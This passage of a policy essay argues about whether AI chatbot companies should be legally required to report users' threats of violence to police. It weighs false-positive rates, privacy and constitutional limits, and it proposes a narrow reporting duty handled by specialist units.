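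The case for a duty to report rests largely on who sets the threshold for reporting. In June 2025, OpenAI did not refer an account to the police because it did not meet the company's threshold. Under the rules OpenAI had eight months later, it would have referred the same account. No public authority set either rule. Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, objects that the public cannot tell whether a safety system works if nobody can examine its threshold. He also warns that a duty to report every disturbing conversation would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police.

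Even accurate reviewers would send the police many mistaken reports, because very few users are planning a killing. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, ten of whom are planning one. If the reviewers identify eight of the ten and wrongly flag one in 10,000 of the other users, the police receive about 1,008 reports, of which 1,000 are mistaken. If each report takes 20 hours to investigate, the police spend about 2,520 hours for each dangerous person reported. They might accept this to prevent a killing, but they would have to take the time from other work.

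Mistaken reports would also harm the people reported. HSBC delayed Jayesh Shah's money because of a mistaken suspicion, while a mistaken report of planned violence could bring armed officers to the home of a crime novelist or a teenager in distress. According to Seek Your Sounds, OpenAI cites the distress such visits cause as a reason for restraint in reporting. If the law punished companies only for failing to report, AI companies would probably report too much, as banks do.

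A duty to search every conversation would affect far more people than those who are reported. Users discuss illnesses, marriages and violent thoughts they will never act on. If they expected the police to read their words, some might stop asking for help and others could switch to open-weight models. In Canada, a law that required companies to search conversations for the police could face a constitutional challenge. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) explains that a law authorising a search must intrude on privacy no more than reasonably necessary.

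I think companies should have a narrow duty to report threats to life. It should apply when a trained reviewer has read the conversation and found a credible threat, even without a date or a named target. The report should go to a specialist unit that can check it against police records before sending anyone to a house, because the unit may know about an earlier threat or a recent gun purchase that the company cannot see. The law should protect people and companies that report honestly, and the unit should publish how many reports turned out to be useful.

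For computer break-ins, the company should warn the victim first. A hospital can disconnect a compromised server within minutes, long before the police identify who was using the account.
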